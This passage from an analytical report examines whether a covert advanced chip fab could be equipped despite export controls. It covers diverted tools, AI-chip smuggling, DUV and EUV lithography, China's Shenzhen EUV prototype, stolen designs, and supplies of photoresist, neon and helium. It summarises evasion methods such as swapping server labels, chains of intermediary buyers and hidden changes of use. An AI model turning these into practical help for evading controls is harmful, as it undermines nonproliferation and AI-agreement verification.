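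Hua Hong could buy tools for years because it had a genuine business in ordinary chips. The letters also left it with other suppliers. ASML and Tokyo Electron have continued to service equipment for Chinese firms and sell them important goods, according to FDD's *Commerce Department Seeks To Undercut Chinese AI Sector by Targeting Chipmakers* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank that favours stricter controls.

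Hua Hong's case is probably the best present-day model for a covert fab in China. The company did not hide the building or the purchases, and outsiders were mistaken only about what one of its plants could make. A party to an AI agreement could try the same thing by putting a small advanced line inside a large ordinary fab, but it would still have to hide the wafers from anyone who inspected the plant.

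### Used tools and shipments to South-East Asia

A covert buyer might also look for second-hand tools. Chipmakers sell machines when they modernise or close a line, and dealers resell them. American controls still apply when the owner of an American tool sends it to another country, but the owner may know less about the rules than the manufacturer does, and the manufacturer may not hear about the sale. A used tool can also be adequate for a fab that makes older types of chip.

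The House Select Committee recommended that exporters sell tools only to their final users, notify BIS of each export and fit the tools with location trackers. These measures resemble MKS's practice of shipping pressure gauges directly from the factory. They would help with new machines, but not with the many that Chinese fabs and other owners already have.

A second possible route is through countries that have few restrictions. American shipments of chipmaking tools to South-East Asia rose in 2025, but the trade figures record only the country where a shipment arrived, so they cannot show whether any of the tools went on to China. Malaysia is a centre of toolmaking where American companies have subsidiaries, so some of the shipments may have been components for tools that the subsidiaries would finish and sell elsewhere. South-East Asian chipmakers could also have bought more tools for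 themselves.

Trade figures can also hide diversions. Applied Materials' unfinished implanters went from the United States to South Korea, which would have looked in the statistics like ordinary trade with an ally. To detect the diversion, an investigator would have needed to follow each machine to SMIC. Trade data is more useful for deciding where to look. If a country imported 500 tools, and its fabs had installed 300 and its factories had used or re-exported 100, investigators would need to account for the other 100.

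### How most of the tools reached China

People often use "smuggling" to mean any transfer of chipmaking tools they think should not have happened, so the word covers at least four kinds of transfer.

| How the tool reached its user | Example | Who, if anyone, broke the rules | Known scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful sale | DUV machines for unrestricted fabs | Nobody | Most of $38 billion in 2024 |
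| Sale to an unlisted affiliate | Tools for SwaySure before December 2024 | Usually nobody | Billions of dollars at most a year, but no exact figure |
| Seller's own violation | Applied Materials' alleged shipments to SMIC | The seller | $126 million over about 20 months |
| Concealed diversion | Mueller's sales to the Soviet Union | The buyer or a middleman | Unknown for China |

Most of the tools were sold lawfully. According to the House Select Committee, Chinese customers spent $38 billion with the five big toolmakers in 2024, which was two-thirds more than in 2022 and 39 per cent of the companies' worldwide revenue. All the equipment that Applied Materials allegedly sent to SMIC through South Korea was worth about a third of one per cent of that $38 billion.

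For four of the five toolmakers, 45 per cent of revenue from China between 2022 and 2024 came from companies that were under some American restriction by 2025. These sales were not necessarily illegal. Some of the companies had not yet been listed when they bought the tools, and some were on lists that restrict investment rather than exports. BIS had also granted licences for sales to SMIC, and Dutch and Japanese companies mostly followed the rules of their own countries. The 45 per cent includes sales to Huawei's unlisted affiliates, except for affiliates that nobody has identified.

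The committee did not look for illegal sales, so its figures can't show how many there were, but they make it very unlikely that smuggling supplied most of the tools. The five companies earned about $59 billion outside China in 2024. To match their open sales to China, smugglers would have had to divert nearly two-thirds of everything the companies sold elsewhere, and many fabs would have been missing their equipment.

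The Soviet Union, by contrast, obtained the "overwhelming share" of its militarily significant Western technology through clandestine acquisition and illegal trade, according to the CIA's *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Its National Security Implications* (1982). It had few legal ways to buy what it wanted, so it built a large organisation to get it illegally. China has had less need for one. The apparent lack of large-scale tool smuggling today may therefore be due more to low demand than to difficulty. If the MATCH Act or an AI agreement closed the legal route, some buyers would presumably turn to smugglers.

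Buying the tools has not yet given China a large supply of AI chips. The House Select Committee cites an American government assessment that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips in 2025, when American companies were expected to deploy over 14 million in the United States alone. Another analysis estimated that Huawei would make 800,000, helped by a stockpile of memory. These estimates differ by a factor of four, even though outsiders knew the main fabs and who sold them their equipment.

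### Why AI chips are easier to smuggle

Concealed diversion is a much larger part of the trade in finished AI chips than of the trade in chipmaking tools. Even Epoch AI's lowest estimate of what smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025 exceeds the American government's estimate of what Huawei was making in a year. American prosecutors have brought several cases, most of them still undecided. Anews' *US tightens AI chip export rules to curb Chinas access* (2026) reports that one indictment alleges people used hairdryers to move serial-number labels from real Nvidia servers to dummy ones. The dummies could then stay behind for anyone who checked, while the real servers went to China.

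It would be harder to do this with an etching tool. A server works in almost any data centre, and its owner can install it without the manufacturer. Most countries have data centres, so a company in Singapore or Malaysia can give a believable reason for ordering thousands of identical servers. Advanced fabs are rare by comparison, and their tools take far more work to connect. The toolmaker's engineers often install the machine and come back to maintain it, so a dummy would have to fool someone who knew what the real one looked like inside.

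Servers, like centrifuges, are useful even if only some of them arrive, so a server smuggler can accept losing some shipments to seizure. A partial set of fab tools is not useful, and a smuggler equipping a fab has to replace every missing type of machine, probably by going back to the same few companies.

The American government has responded mainly to the trade in chips. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes a rule of November 2026 that requires licences, with some exceptions, for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates. The rule did not extend this requirement to chipmaking tools. According to Eastland, the defence bill would also require exported AI chips to have a way of tracking their location or monitoring stocks.

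Servers' advantages over tools largely disappear if a tool moves between two fabs in the same country. The move crosses no border, and the machine may have arrived with a valid licence or without needing one. By one estimate in the Hindustan Times, Chinese fabs have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023. A covert fab that needed five would take about 1.5 per cent of the total. The owner would still have to take the machines apart, move them and get them working again without the manufacturer noticing.

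## Whether lithography machines could be bought secretly or copied

A diverted DUV machine could be useful to a covert fab because it can print AI chips without an EUV machine, but the fab has to do far more work on each wafer.

### What DUV and EUV machines can print

The finest pattern that a lithography machine can print in one exposure is roughly

*R* = *k* × *λ* ÷ *NA*

where *R* is half the distance from one line to the next, *λ* is the wavelength of the light, and *NA*, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a range of angles the optics can use. The factor *k* depends on how well the fab controls the process, and for a single exposure it can't go below 0.25.

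The best DUV machines use light of 193 nanometres. They are *immersion* machines, which hold a thin layer of water between the last lens and the wafer to raise the numerical aperture, in this case to 1.35. With *k* at just under 0.27, they can print lines at a half-distance of 38 nanometres. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Even with a much lower aperture of 0.33 and an easier *k* of 0.32, an EUV machine gets down to 13 nanometres. (The names of chip generations, such as "7-nanometre", are labels and don't measure any one feature.)

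A fab without EUV can still print dense patterns by *multiple patterning*, which divides each pattern into several sparser ones and exposes and etches them one after another in the same layer. Each exposure has to line up with the previous ones to within a few nanometres. Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* reports that a 7-nanometre chip takes up to 34 patterning steps this way, compared with nine using EUV. If each of the 25 extra steps took five operations, and each operation succeeded 99.9 per cent of the time, the 125 extra operations would ruin about 12 per cent of the chips that would otherwise have worked. The extra steps also keep the wafers in the fab much longer.

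Multiple patterning is nonetheless a proven method. TSMC used it for its first 7-nanometre chips, and SMIC has used it to make a phone processor for Huawei. Below 7 nanometres, EUV is "effectively indispensable", the head of South Korea's chip industry association told The Korea Herald. That judgement is at least partly commercial, since Hartware's *China startet Serienfertigung eigener DUV-Lithographiesysteme* (2026) notes that chipmakers use ASML's newest immersion machine even for 5-nanometre chips. An industry official told the paper that if a fab needs several exposures to match one EUV exposure, "the economics simply don't work". That may matter less to the owner of a covert fab, who isn't trying to sell chips at a profit.

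Such a fab would not need many DUV machines either. In the worst case calculated earlier, with inferior chips and a 20 per cent yield, it had to process 3,470 wafers a month. If each wafer needed 80 exposures and a machine could do 150 wafers an hour, about half the speed of a recent ASML immersion model, the exposures would take about 1,850 machine-hours a month. Three machines could do that if they rarely broke down.

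### Why an EUV machine is hard to buy secretly

The second of the five conditions, that several firms sell each item or the buyer can make it, fails more completely for EUV machines than for anything Khan's customers bought. ASML is the only seller, and it shipped 48 machines in 2025. It planned to build at least 60 in 2026 and later at least 80 a year, according to Jacobs in *ASML plans to build at least 60 EUV machines this year*. The Korea Herald gives a figure of about 70 a year. At the 2025 rate, one missing machine would be about 2 per cent of the world's annual production, whereas Khan's associates could have lost a hundred centrifuge casings without anyone outside the network noticing.

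The machine is also very hard to move. It weighs about 180 tonnes and is roughly the size of a school bus, and ASML delivers it in several cargo planes. In an interview by 한 (2026), *"다음 세대는 정말 답이 없습니다" 삼성·SK가 싹쓸이한 EUV의 진짜 유통기한*, Kwon Seok-joon, a professor at Sungkyunkwan University in South Korea, says that installing a machine takes several months. Checking that it prints chips to specification takes several more, and so does finding the faults that appear only in mass production. He puts the total at one and a half to two years at least, for companies such as Samsung that have ASML's full cooperation.

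A secret buyer would need help from ASML or from one of the few chipmakers that own the machines. A chipmaker that gave one up would lose an asset worth at least about $180 million and some of its capacity to make its most profitable chips. It would also have to explain the missing machine to ASML, which keeps track of the machines it has sold.

### The rumour of June 2026

In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had told ASML's senior executives that an EUV machine might be operating in China. ASML replied that it had never shipped an EUV machine to China, or any component specially designed for one (Gore-Langton, *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*, 2026). The Dutch foreign ministry told Bloomberg that the Netherlands enforces its restrictions "very strictly" (NL Times, *US commerce secretary raises concerns over reports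 ASML machine reached China*, 2026).

ASML had already been dealing with the allegation for some weeks. After a meeting with Lutnick in April, it circulated a document in Washington listing 314 EUV machines in use worldwide and 26 retired ones, none of them in China. TechSpot's *The Trump administration suspects an ASML chipmaking machine made it into China* (2026) reports that ASML also claimed it would automatically detect if a machine lost its connection, and that customers could not move one without ASML's help.

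The officials behind the story did not give their names or show any documents. They accused ASML of bad faith and said it had sent China specialised transport equipment and other components connected with EUV, which ASML denied. They did not claim to have proof of a working machine. Gore-Langton adds that American officials had aired similar suspicions before, also without evidence. *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality* (Liu, 2026) reports that some industry observers ridiculed the idea, mainly because of the machine's size and the support it needs.

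Most of the detailed evidence against the rumour comes from ASML, which could lose a great deal if it were true. But the physical objections don't depend on ASML's account. Somebody would have had to fly the machine to China in several loads and spend months installing it, and no one has named the flights, the fab or the chipmaker whose machine disappeared.

The allegation about components is harder to dismiss, because a component can fit in a crate and a retired machine has no connection that would drop when parts were removed. Six months earlier, Reuters had reported that engineers in China were building their own EUV machine partly with second-hand ASML parts. If American officials had intelligence about such parts, they might have mistaken it for evidence of a complete machine, although no public evidence shows that this happened.

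### Why older DUV machines are different

A covert fab in China could take its DUV machines from an existing fab. The Centre for Technology & Statecraft, a Washington group, estimates that Chinese chipmakers imported 343 of ASML's immersion machines between 2012 and early 2026. Tom's Hardware's *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking* says that 270 of them are the NXT:1980i, which is accurate enough for multiple patterning at 7 nanometres. Chinese firms bought about 179 of these in 2024 and 2025 for more than $13 billion, or over $70 million each.

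ASML's accounts are consistent with the CTS figures but are not enough to confirm them. The company sold 260 immersion machines worldwide in those two years, and China was an unusually large customer. Nobody has said publicly how many of the 343 still work. A Korea Herald article of August 2026 describes Chinese chipmakers as relying largely on older machines without immersion, which is hard to reconcile with CTS's count and with the 7-nanometre chips that SMIC has sold.

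The DUV machines also have a legitimate use in making older kinds of chip, and Chinese fabs bought many of them for that purpose. Until September 2024, Chinese buyers could get an NXT:1980i without a Dutch licence. A fab can later use the same machine to make 7-nanometre chips, and its owner would need to conceal only the change of use, much as Hua Hong reportedly did in Shanghai.

Used machines of this generation are also for sale on the secondary market, according to *Китайские чипмейкеры накопили 343 иммерсионных DUV-сканера* (2026), a Russian summary of CTS's findings. This market matters most to an industrial state with no toolmakers. Such a state could not get an EUV machine from anyone, but it might persuade a dealer that it wanted an old DUV machine to make chips for cars. It would then have to learn multiple patterning, which SMIC's engineers already know.

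ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, defends the continued sale of some DUV machines to China. In an interview reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *ASML CEO富凯：我们注重商业信誉！彻查全球314台EUV光刻机后无一台在中国大陆* (2026), he said that ASML had held almost 100 per cent of the Chinese market for nearly 30 years. He argues that selling China machines more than a decade behind the best preserves that gap, while a complete ban would make Chinese firms work harder on their own. Fouquet has an obvious commercial interest in saying so. His argument is also less reassuring for an AI agreement than for trade policy, because a machine ten years behind can still print an AI chip.

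### The EUV prototype in Shenzhen

A buyer that can't obtain an EUV machine may try to build one. The most detailed account of such an attempt is the Reuters investigation mentioned earlier, which Daily Sabah republished in full as *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025). It describes how a team of former ASML engineers completed a prototype in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen in early 2025. The prototype generated EUV light but had not produced a working chip. The account relies mainly on two anonymous people familiar with the project. Neither the Chinese government nor Huawei, which helps coordinate the work, answered Reuters' questions.

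China began by recruiting semiconductor experts abroad, offering them signing bonuses from 2019 that started at 3–5 million yuan ($420,000–700,000). The Shenzhen team included Chinese-born engineers who had recently retired from ASML and so were less constrained by professional ties. At least one received an identity card in a false name along with his bonus, and found that former colleagues on the team were also using aliases. The people who spoke to Reuters said the team could hardly have reverse-engineered the machine without the former ASML engineers.

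The project salvaged some parts from older ASML machines and bought others second-hand from ASML's suppliers, sometimes through chains of intermediary companies that hid the final buyer. It also used export-restricted components made by the Japanese firms Nikon and Canon. Canon said it knew of no such reports, and Nikon declined to comment. A separate team of about 100 recent graduates took apart and reassembled components of DUV and EUV machines while a camera over each desk recorded their work. Anyone who succeeded in reassembling a component got a bonus.

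Khan would have recognized these buying methods, but the Shenzhen project's recruitment went well beyond his. His network had Urs Tinner to supervise the production of ordinary parts, whereas the Shenzhen project hired a group of people who had worked on the machine it meant to copy. The fourth condition requires the buyer to obtain the know-how as well as the designs, and the project evidently obtained the know-how for a good part of an EUV machine.

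The prototype was still crude. Its builders failed to match the size of ASML's machine and made theirs many times larger to get more power, and it filled nearly a whole factory floor. The main difficulty was the optics. Almost every material absorbs EUV light, so the machine has to guide it with extremely precise mirrors instead of lenses. Carl Zeiss supplies ASML's mirrors, and each takes months to make. A Chinese research institute in Changchun managed to direct the light into the prototype's optical system, but that system needed much more work.

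The government aimed to make chips on the prototype in 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. ASML took about 18 years to go from its first working prototype in 2001 to the first commercial chips in 2019. At the same pace, China would reach commercial chips in 2043. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because ASML had to find out whether the technology could work at all. Jeff Koch, an analyst and former ASML engineer, told Reuters that China was not "starting from zero" and that only the timing was in question.

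### What Chinese firms have shown since

No later report describes the prototype making chips. In October 2026, the Tribune's *Experts see political signaling behind China's EUV claims* still described it as producing only light. Chinese media claimed in March 2025 that Huawei would begin trial production with EUV that year and mass production in 2026, but Tom's Hardware notes that no primary source confirmed this.

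The most advanced piece of Chinese EUV equipment on public display is a light source. Langdao Silex, a company founded in 2024 on the work of a Tsinghua University laboratory, exhibited it in Shanghai in autumn 2026. The company claims an output of more than 15 watts, over 100 hours of continuous operation, and 90 per cent domestic components. Its staff said the remaining 10 per cent was mainly key parts whose import was blocked. 世界新聞網's *打破壟斷* reported that Chinese firms can make these parts too, but that their versions are less stable.

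A commercial machine needs about 500 watts. In *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, Jo (2026) reports that Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, suggested China publicises such prototypes partly to persuade the United States that its restrictions are pointless. Another professor pointed out that state-funded projects have to show results and publicity attracts investors. Both explanations fit a trade fair exhibit better than the Shenzhen prototype, whose builders had orders to keep it secret.

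A weak light source would also matter less to a covert fab than to a commercial one. If speed falls in proportion to power, a machine that handles 220 wafers an hour at 500 watts would handle six or seven at 15 watts, which is far too slow for a company like Samsung. But a covert fab making 230 wafers a month, with nine EUV exposures each, would need only 2,070 exposures, which would take about two weeks at six an hour. This assumes that every other part of the machine, including the mirrors, is as good as ASML's. A copier who could make such mirrors could probably tolerate a weak light source, at least for a small number of wafers.

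China has made more concrete progress in DUV. In July 2026 The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun producing immersion DUV machines, with about five due that year and roughly 20 in 2027. The first were to go to SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT. A Reuters report carried by The Standard, *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* (2026), identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology. Hartware names a different maker, Yuliangsheng, but the two accounts are compatible because Aishengna shares an address with Yuliangsheng and has absorbed teams from it, as well as from SMEE, China's older lithography company.

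Twenty machines a year would be about 15 per cent of the 131 immersion machines that ASML sold in 2025. Reuters' source said that the Chinese machine needed further testing and was far from matching ASML's. The Chinese machine's accuracy and speed are not public, and some key components reportedly still come from Japan. It is also thought to have only one stage, the platform that carries the wafer. An ASML machine has two, so it can measure one wafer while exposing another.

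South Korea's industry minister called the news "shocking and faster than expected". Engineers there were more cautious. In The Korea Herald's *China's homegrown DUV jolts chip industry, but yield test looms*, Shim Dae-yong, a former vice-president of the memory maker SK hynix, said it would take two to three years to find out whether the machine suited mass production, and that yields might start at 10 to 20 per cent. SK hynix itself had needed two to three years to get good yields from immersion machines it bought from ASML. In October Ahn recalled an earlier Chinese announcement of a DUV machine and said he had not yet heard of anyone using it in mass production.

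The forecasts look contradictory partly because they refer to different achievements.

| Achievement | Expected date | Whose estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Working chips from the Shenzhen prototype | 2028 | Chinese government's target |
| Working chips from the Shenzhen prototype | 2030 | People close to the project |
| Low-power Chinese EUV light source in production | 2029–31 | Langdao Silex |
| Chinese EUV machine fit for mass production | Probably not before 2036 | Ahn |
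| Chinese immersion DUV machine proven in a fab | 2028–29 | Shim |
| Chinese immersion DUV on a commercial scale | Mid-2030s | AI Futures Project |

The last forecast dates from June 2026, a month before the news from Shanghai, and *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) treats it as already refuted. The forecast may still prove right, because five untested machines do not amount to commercial-scale production. For a covert fab, though, the date when a machine first makes usable chips, however slowly, is more relevant, and it comes several years before commercial success.

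### Stolen designs

Khan's career as a supplier began with copied blueprints. Courts have found that people also stole secrets from ASML and chipmakers, but those were a different kind of theft.

In 2018 an American court found that XTAL, a small Californian competitor set up by former ASML employees, had taken ASML's secrets. These mostly concerned software for working out the patterns on photomasks. ASML won a judgment of $845 million the following year but did not recover the money. According to court documents cited by Reuters, the defendant, a former engineer, filed for bankruptcy and continued to operate in Beijing with support from the Chinese government.

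The other case involved memory chips. UMC, a Taiwanese chipmaker, hired engineers from the American firm Micron, who brought files on Micron's manufacturing process with them. UMC was then developing memory chips for Fujian Jinhua, a state-backed Chinese company. In 2020 UMC pleaded guilty in the United States to trade-secret theft and agreed to a fine of $60 million. An American judge acquitted Jinhua in 2024, but its plans for mass production had stalled after the United States cut it off from American equipment in 2018.

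Khan took designs for a complete machine and a list of firms that could supply it. Neither of the later thefts provided anything comparable. One was of software, which can be used immediately but can't print a wafer, and the other was of Micron's files, which were recipes for a fab that already had its tools. ASML also told Reuters that it lets only selected employees see its EUV information, whereas Khan, a subcontractor's employee, had an office in Urenco's plant.

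A thief who obtained every drawing ASML has for an EUV machine would know what shape each mirror had to be and how smooth, but not how to polish it or measure such small errors, because Zeiss does that work. The thief would have to steal from Zeiss too. For the mirrors, the most difficult part of the machine, a supplier list like Khan's would include only Zeiss. The thief would then have to steal from another firm for the laser, since ASML developed its light source over more than 20 years with the American company Cymer, which it later bought, and the German laser maker TRUMPF.

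Drawings from ASML would still save a capable buyer years of trying things that don't work. As with centrifuges, they would help a country like Libya least and one that already has good optical institutes most. Nikon and Canon dominated lithography before ASML did and had excellent optics of their own, yet neither ever brought an EUV machine to market, which suggests how much else is needed. Ahn told The Korea Herald in April 2026 that tasks such as controlling stray particles and hydrogen inside the machine take decades of accumulated know-how.

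Copying a leader can also commit the copier to the leader's hardest problems, as Montgomery argued about Pakistan's centrifuges. China has partly hedged against this. Langdao Silex makes EUV light as ASML does, by firing a laser at tin, while the toolmaker SiCarrier has described a method that combines a laser with an electrical discharge. But at a trade fair in 2026, SiCarrier showed no EUV machine, and at most a small model of one.

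### What the prototype is evidence of

The Shenzhen prototype supports two opposite views of export controls. The first is that parts and expertise get past them, so a state that can hire the people and buy the parts will eventually have the machine. Restricted Japanese components reached a secret laboratory, intermediaries hid who was buying others, and engineers who had promised ASML confidentiality went to work there under false names. According to Reuters, European privacy laws limit how far ASML can track former employees, and the company says it cannot control where they work.

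The opposing view is that the leaks have achieved very little. When Reuters reported on China's drive for self-sufficiency, it had been under way for six years, with the president's personal backing and thousands of engineers across the country. In EUV, it had produced only a machine the size of a factory floor that could generate light. Tom's Hardware goes further, saying it is impossible to build an EUV machine from spare parts or reverse-engineer one from its components.

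The second opinion describes the present situation better, though "impossible" is too strong for a project with this much money and time. What leaked either existed in many copies or was known to people who could change jobs. The project could not get mirrors of Zeiss's quality, which no other firm makes and which Zeiss sells only to ASML. Steel rotors were a similar gap in Khan's deliveries to Libya. The recruits' backgrounds may also have contributed, since engineers from ASML would know much more about fitting a light source and optics together than about how Zeiss polishes a mirror.

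The first opinion may still prove right in the long run. Iran took more than 16 years to get from the P-2 drawings to a carbon-fibre centrifuge installed in a plant, and throughout that time an observer could have said that the drawings had been of little use. Nothing suggests that China will end its programme, as Libya did, and its institutes presumably learn something about making better mirrors from each year of failed ones.

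Aishengna's DUV machines might become a problem for an AI agreement well before then. If the company keeps to its plans, it will have delivered about 25 by the end of 2027, and three might be enough for the covert fab considered above if they ran at a reasonable speed. ASML would have no record of them, and the government could decide where to install them. Yields of 10 to 20 per cent would ruin an ordinary chipmaker, but the owner of a covert fab could make up for them by processing more wafers, provided that Japan kept supplying the parts or Chinese firms learned to make them.

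## Gases, chemicals, spare parts and service

An enrichment plant consumes one raw material, uranium hexafluoride, which keeps for years in sealed steel cylinders. Its centrifuges break down, but a state that built its own machines, as Iran did, can usually build replacements. The third of the five conditions, that the plant can keep running without its sellers after delivery, therefore held fairly well for centrifuges, though Iran and Pakistan kept importing some materials and parts.

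A fab consumes a much longer list of supplies, including blank wafers, the light-sensitive coating called *photoresist*, acids, gases, polishing compounds and machine parts that wear out. If it runs out of photoresist, it can't finish another wafer. In *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, a CSET policy brief, Saif Khan (2021) compared photoresist to printer ink cartridges. He thought cutting it off could shrink China's advanced fabs faster than a ban on equipment, because imported tools might take years to fall into disrepair.

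### Common chemicals and scarce ones

Most of a fab's chemicals are common ones that specialist firms have made unusually pure. A trace of metal can change how silicon conducts, and a speck of dust may be larger than the transistor it lands on. The industry grades purity by the number of nines in the percentage, so a 5N gas is 99.999 per cent pure and may contain ten parts per million of impurities. The purest hydrogen fluoride, which fabs use to etch and clean wafers, is 12N, with no more than one part per trillion of impurities.

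Raw hydrogen fluoride is not scarce. Chemical firms make it by treating the mineral fluorspar with sulphuric acid, and ETNews reports that most of it comes from China. A covert fab could buy it as an ordinary industrial good, but would need a refiner to remove impurities such as arsenic. The purchase might attract attention because hydrogen fluoride is also used to make uranium hexafluoride and some chemical weapons.

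Photoresist is harder to replace because even pure ingredients are of little use without the formula. The maker blends polymers, light-sensitive compounds and solvent to suit a particular kind of lithography. The Japan Times (2019) reported that three Japanese firms, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, JSR and Shin-Etsu Chemical, held roughly 90 per cent of the market for EUV photoresist. Tokyo Ohka Kogyo told the Taipei Times that a new photoresist takes up to two years to develop. A fab with only DUV machines would not need EUV photoresist, but it would still need photoresist for immersion DUV. In 2021 Saif Khan listed advanced photoresists among the materials that China could get only from the United States and its allies.

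The storage times in the table are typical ones and vary between products.

| Item | Who makes the advanced grade | How long it keeps | Who else buys it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank wafers | Five large firms in Japan, Taiwan, Germany and South Korea, and several in China | Years, if the fab cleans them again before use | Makers of ordinary chips |
| Photoresist | Mostly Japanese firms | 6–12 months, chilled | Makers of ordinary chips, for the older types |
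| Hydrogen fluoride | Japanese and South Korean refiners, among others | A year or more | Many industries, in less pure grades |
| Other acids, peroxide and solvents | Chemical firms in many countries | About a year for peroxide, longer for most others | Many industries, in less pure grades |
| Deposition and etching gases | Industrial gas companies | Mostly years, less for some special compounds | Solar-panel and display factories |
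| Neon | Purifiers in Ukraine, China and elsewhere | Indefinitely | Mainly users of lasers |
| Wearing parts | Toolmakers and their suppliers | Mostly years | Owners of the same tool |

Plasma slowly erodes the rings that surround the wafer in an etching tool, and the chamber of a DUV machine's laser also wears out. Such parts have few uses outside chipmaking. Many fit only one model of tool, so a seller who receives an order for one of these can tell which model the buyer owns.

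### Japan's controls of 2019

In July 2019 Japan tightened its controls on sales to South Korea of hydrogen fluoride, photoresist and fluorinated polyimide, a plastic used mainly in displays. It said South Korea had not done enough to prevent the resale of sensitive goods, though a dispute over wartime labour was reportedly also a reason for the decision. Sales remained legal, but exporters that had shipped under a general licence now had to apply for a separate licence for each contract and name the end user.

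Makioka and Zhang (2023), in *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade*, compared Japan's exports of the three materials to South Korea with its exports of other goods and its exports to other countries. They estimate that the controls cut exports of hydrogen fluoride to South Korea by 87.9 per cent in value and 97.5 per cent in quantity. Exports of photoresist and polyimide did not fall. The controls on those two materials covered only EUV photoresist and some types of polyimide, and in December 2019 Japan went back to three-year licences for some photoresist sales. The episode therefore shows how a chip industry coped with losing most of its Japanese hydrogen fluoride, but not how it would have coped with losing Japanese photoresist.

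South Korean firms replaced the hydrogen fluoride quickly. LG Display had finished testing a substitute by early September 2019, according to Aju Daily, though the company would not confirm using it in production. Mizuho Bank says the chemical firm Soulbrain was mass-producing 12N liquid by January 2020 and SK Materials was making 5N gas by June. On the published figures, Soulbrain's product was about as pure as a leading Japanese producer's. ETNews reports that South Korea's imports of hydrogen fluoride from all countries fell from $112.9 million in 2019 to $73.0 million in 2020, so the country had not simply switched to Chinese suppliers. Japan's exports of hydrogen fluoride to the United States rose by 94.6 per cent, and Makioka and Zhang raise the possibility that part of this went on to South Korea.

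Photoresist took much longer. Samsung began using a South Korean EUV photoresist in mass production only around December 2022, more than three years after the controls (ETNews 2022). One obstacle was the solvent. KED Global reports that Chemtronics, a South Korean company, needed four years to develop one that was 99.999 per cent pure.

Sources disagree about how far South Korea has reduced its dependence on Japanese photoresist. The Asia Business Daily's *Resolving Supply Uncertainty of Photoresists with 70% Dependency Rate* puts Japan's share of photoresist imports at 88.3 per cent in 2019 and 77.4 per cent in 2022. For 2024, SemiMedia (2025) gives 65.4 per cent, but DIGITIMES gives about 95 per cent. They may be counting different products, since trade statistics group several kinds of photoresist with other photographic chemicals. According to Digital Today, South Korea now makes more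 of the general-purpose materials itself, but its dependence on Japan rises again with each more advanced process. Some of the new domestic supply also comes from Japanese companies. Makioka and Zhang found that Japanese companies' subsidiaries in South Korea increased their output after 2019, and JSR has been building an EUV photoresist plant there.

Purifying a common chemical took about six months, while copying a recipe took more than three years. A covert fab would probably need longer for both. Soulbrain already had a new plant under construction in August 2019, and it could test its product openly with the large chipmakers Samsung and SK hynix. A covert fab would have to test each new chemical on its own few production lines, or ask a supplier for help without revealing which chip was affected or what had gone wrong.

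### The loss of Ukrainian neon, and of Qatari helium

The laser in a DUV machine runs on a gas mixture that is mostly neon. Neon makes up 0.0018 per cent of the air, so only the largest air-separation plants, which usually stand beside steelworks, collect enough to sell. Ukraine inherited such plants from the Soviet steel industry and supplied about half the world's neon (DeCarlo and Goodman, *Ukraine, Neon, and Semiconductors*, 2022). In March 2022, after Russia invaded, the two main Ukrainian producers stopped work. TechCentral's *Neon gas crisis threatens world’s chip supplies* (2022) estimated that they had made 45 to 54 per cent of the neon pure enough for chipmaking. Russia, another large producer, announced limits on its own exports a few months later, according to the optics and photonics society SPIE.

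Before a fab can use gas from a new source, it has to check that the gas meets its requirements, which DeCarlo and Goodman say takes 3 to 18 months. The European Union's Joint Research Centre collected media estimates of chipmakers' neon stocks, which ranged from 1 to 12 months. A firm with one month's stock could therefore have had a gap of up to 17 months to fill, while a firm with a year's stock could have had up to nine months to spare.

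No large chipmaker is known to have shut a fab for lack of neon, partly because many had early warning. After Russia occupied Crimea in 2014, the price of neon reportedly rose by more than 600 per cent. Some chipmakers then found other suppliers or built up stocks, and Ukraine's share of the market fell from about 70 per cent to about 50. By 2022 ASML reportedly bought only a fifth of its neon from the region. China had added a good deal of capacity, and a South Korean steelmaker had opened a neon plant that January, according to the Royal Society of Chemistry. Much of the substitution therefore took place in the eight years before the supply stopped, though American buyers had done less and still got nearly all their chip-grade neon from Ukraine.

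Buyers had less warning of the helium shortage. Iranian strikes halted production at Ras Laffan in Qatar at the start of March 2026, removing about 30 per cent of world supply. Fabs use helium to cool wafers and to find leaks in vacuum chambers, and it has no workable substitute for either use, according to Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat*. South Korea had bought 64.7 per cent of its helium from Qatar the year before. *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026) puts Qatar's share of Taiwan's rare-gas imports at nearly 88 per cent.

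By the end of March the Swiss firm VAT, which makes components for chipmaking tools, said the shortage was affecting its production, according to Reuters' *Helium Shortage Has Started Impacting Tech Supply Chains, Execs Say* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Qatar helium shutdown puts chip supply chain on a two-week clock* reports, however, that SK hynix said it had enough in stock and TSMC expected no notable effect. Wang (2026), in *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*, found from customs data that by mid-July the United States had become the main supplier of helium and other noble gases to these three countries, a change that took about four and a half months.

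They could do so because they were large and valued customers. In a shortage, suppliers and governments decide who goes without. China temporarily banned helium exports on 10 July to protect its own users, according to *China's temporary helium export ban* (Hsiao, 2026). A small buyer hiding behind a trading company would have little claim on a supplier that was rationing its regular customers. But a covert fab inside China would be among the users such a ban protects.

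### What happens when the toolmakers' engineers leave

Fabs also depend on the companies that made their tools to install them and then to provide replacement parts, repairs and software updates. The House Select Committee on the CCP said in 2026 that advanced tools constantly need such parts, repairs and updates.

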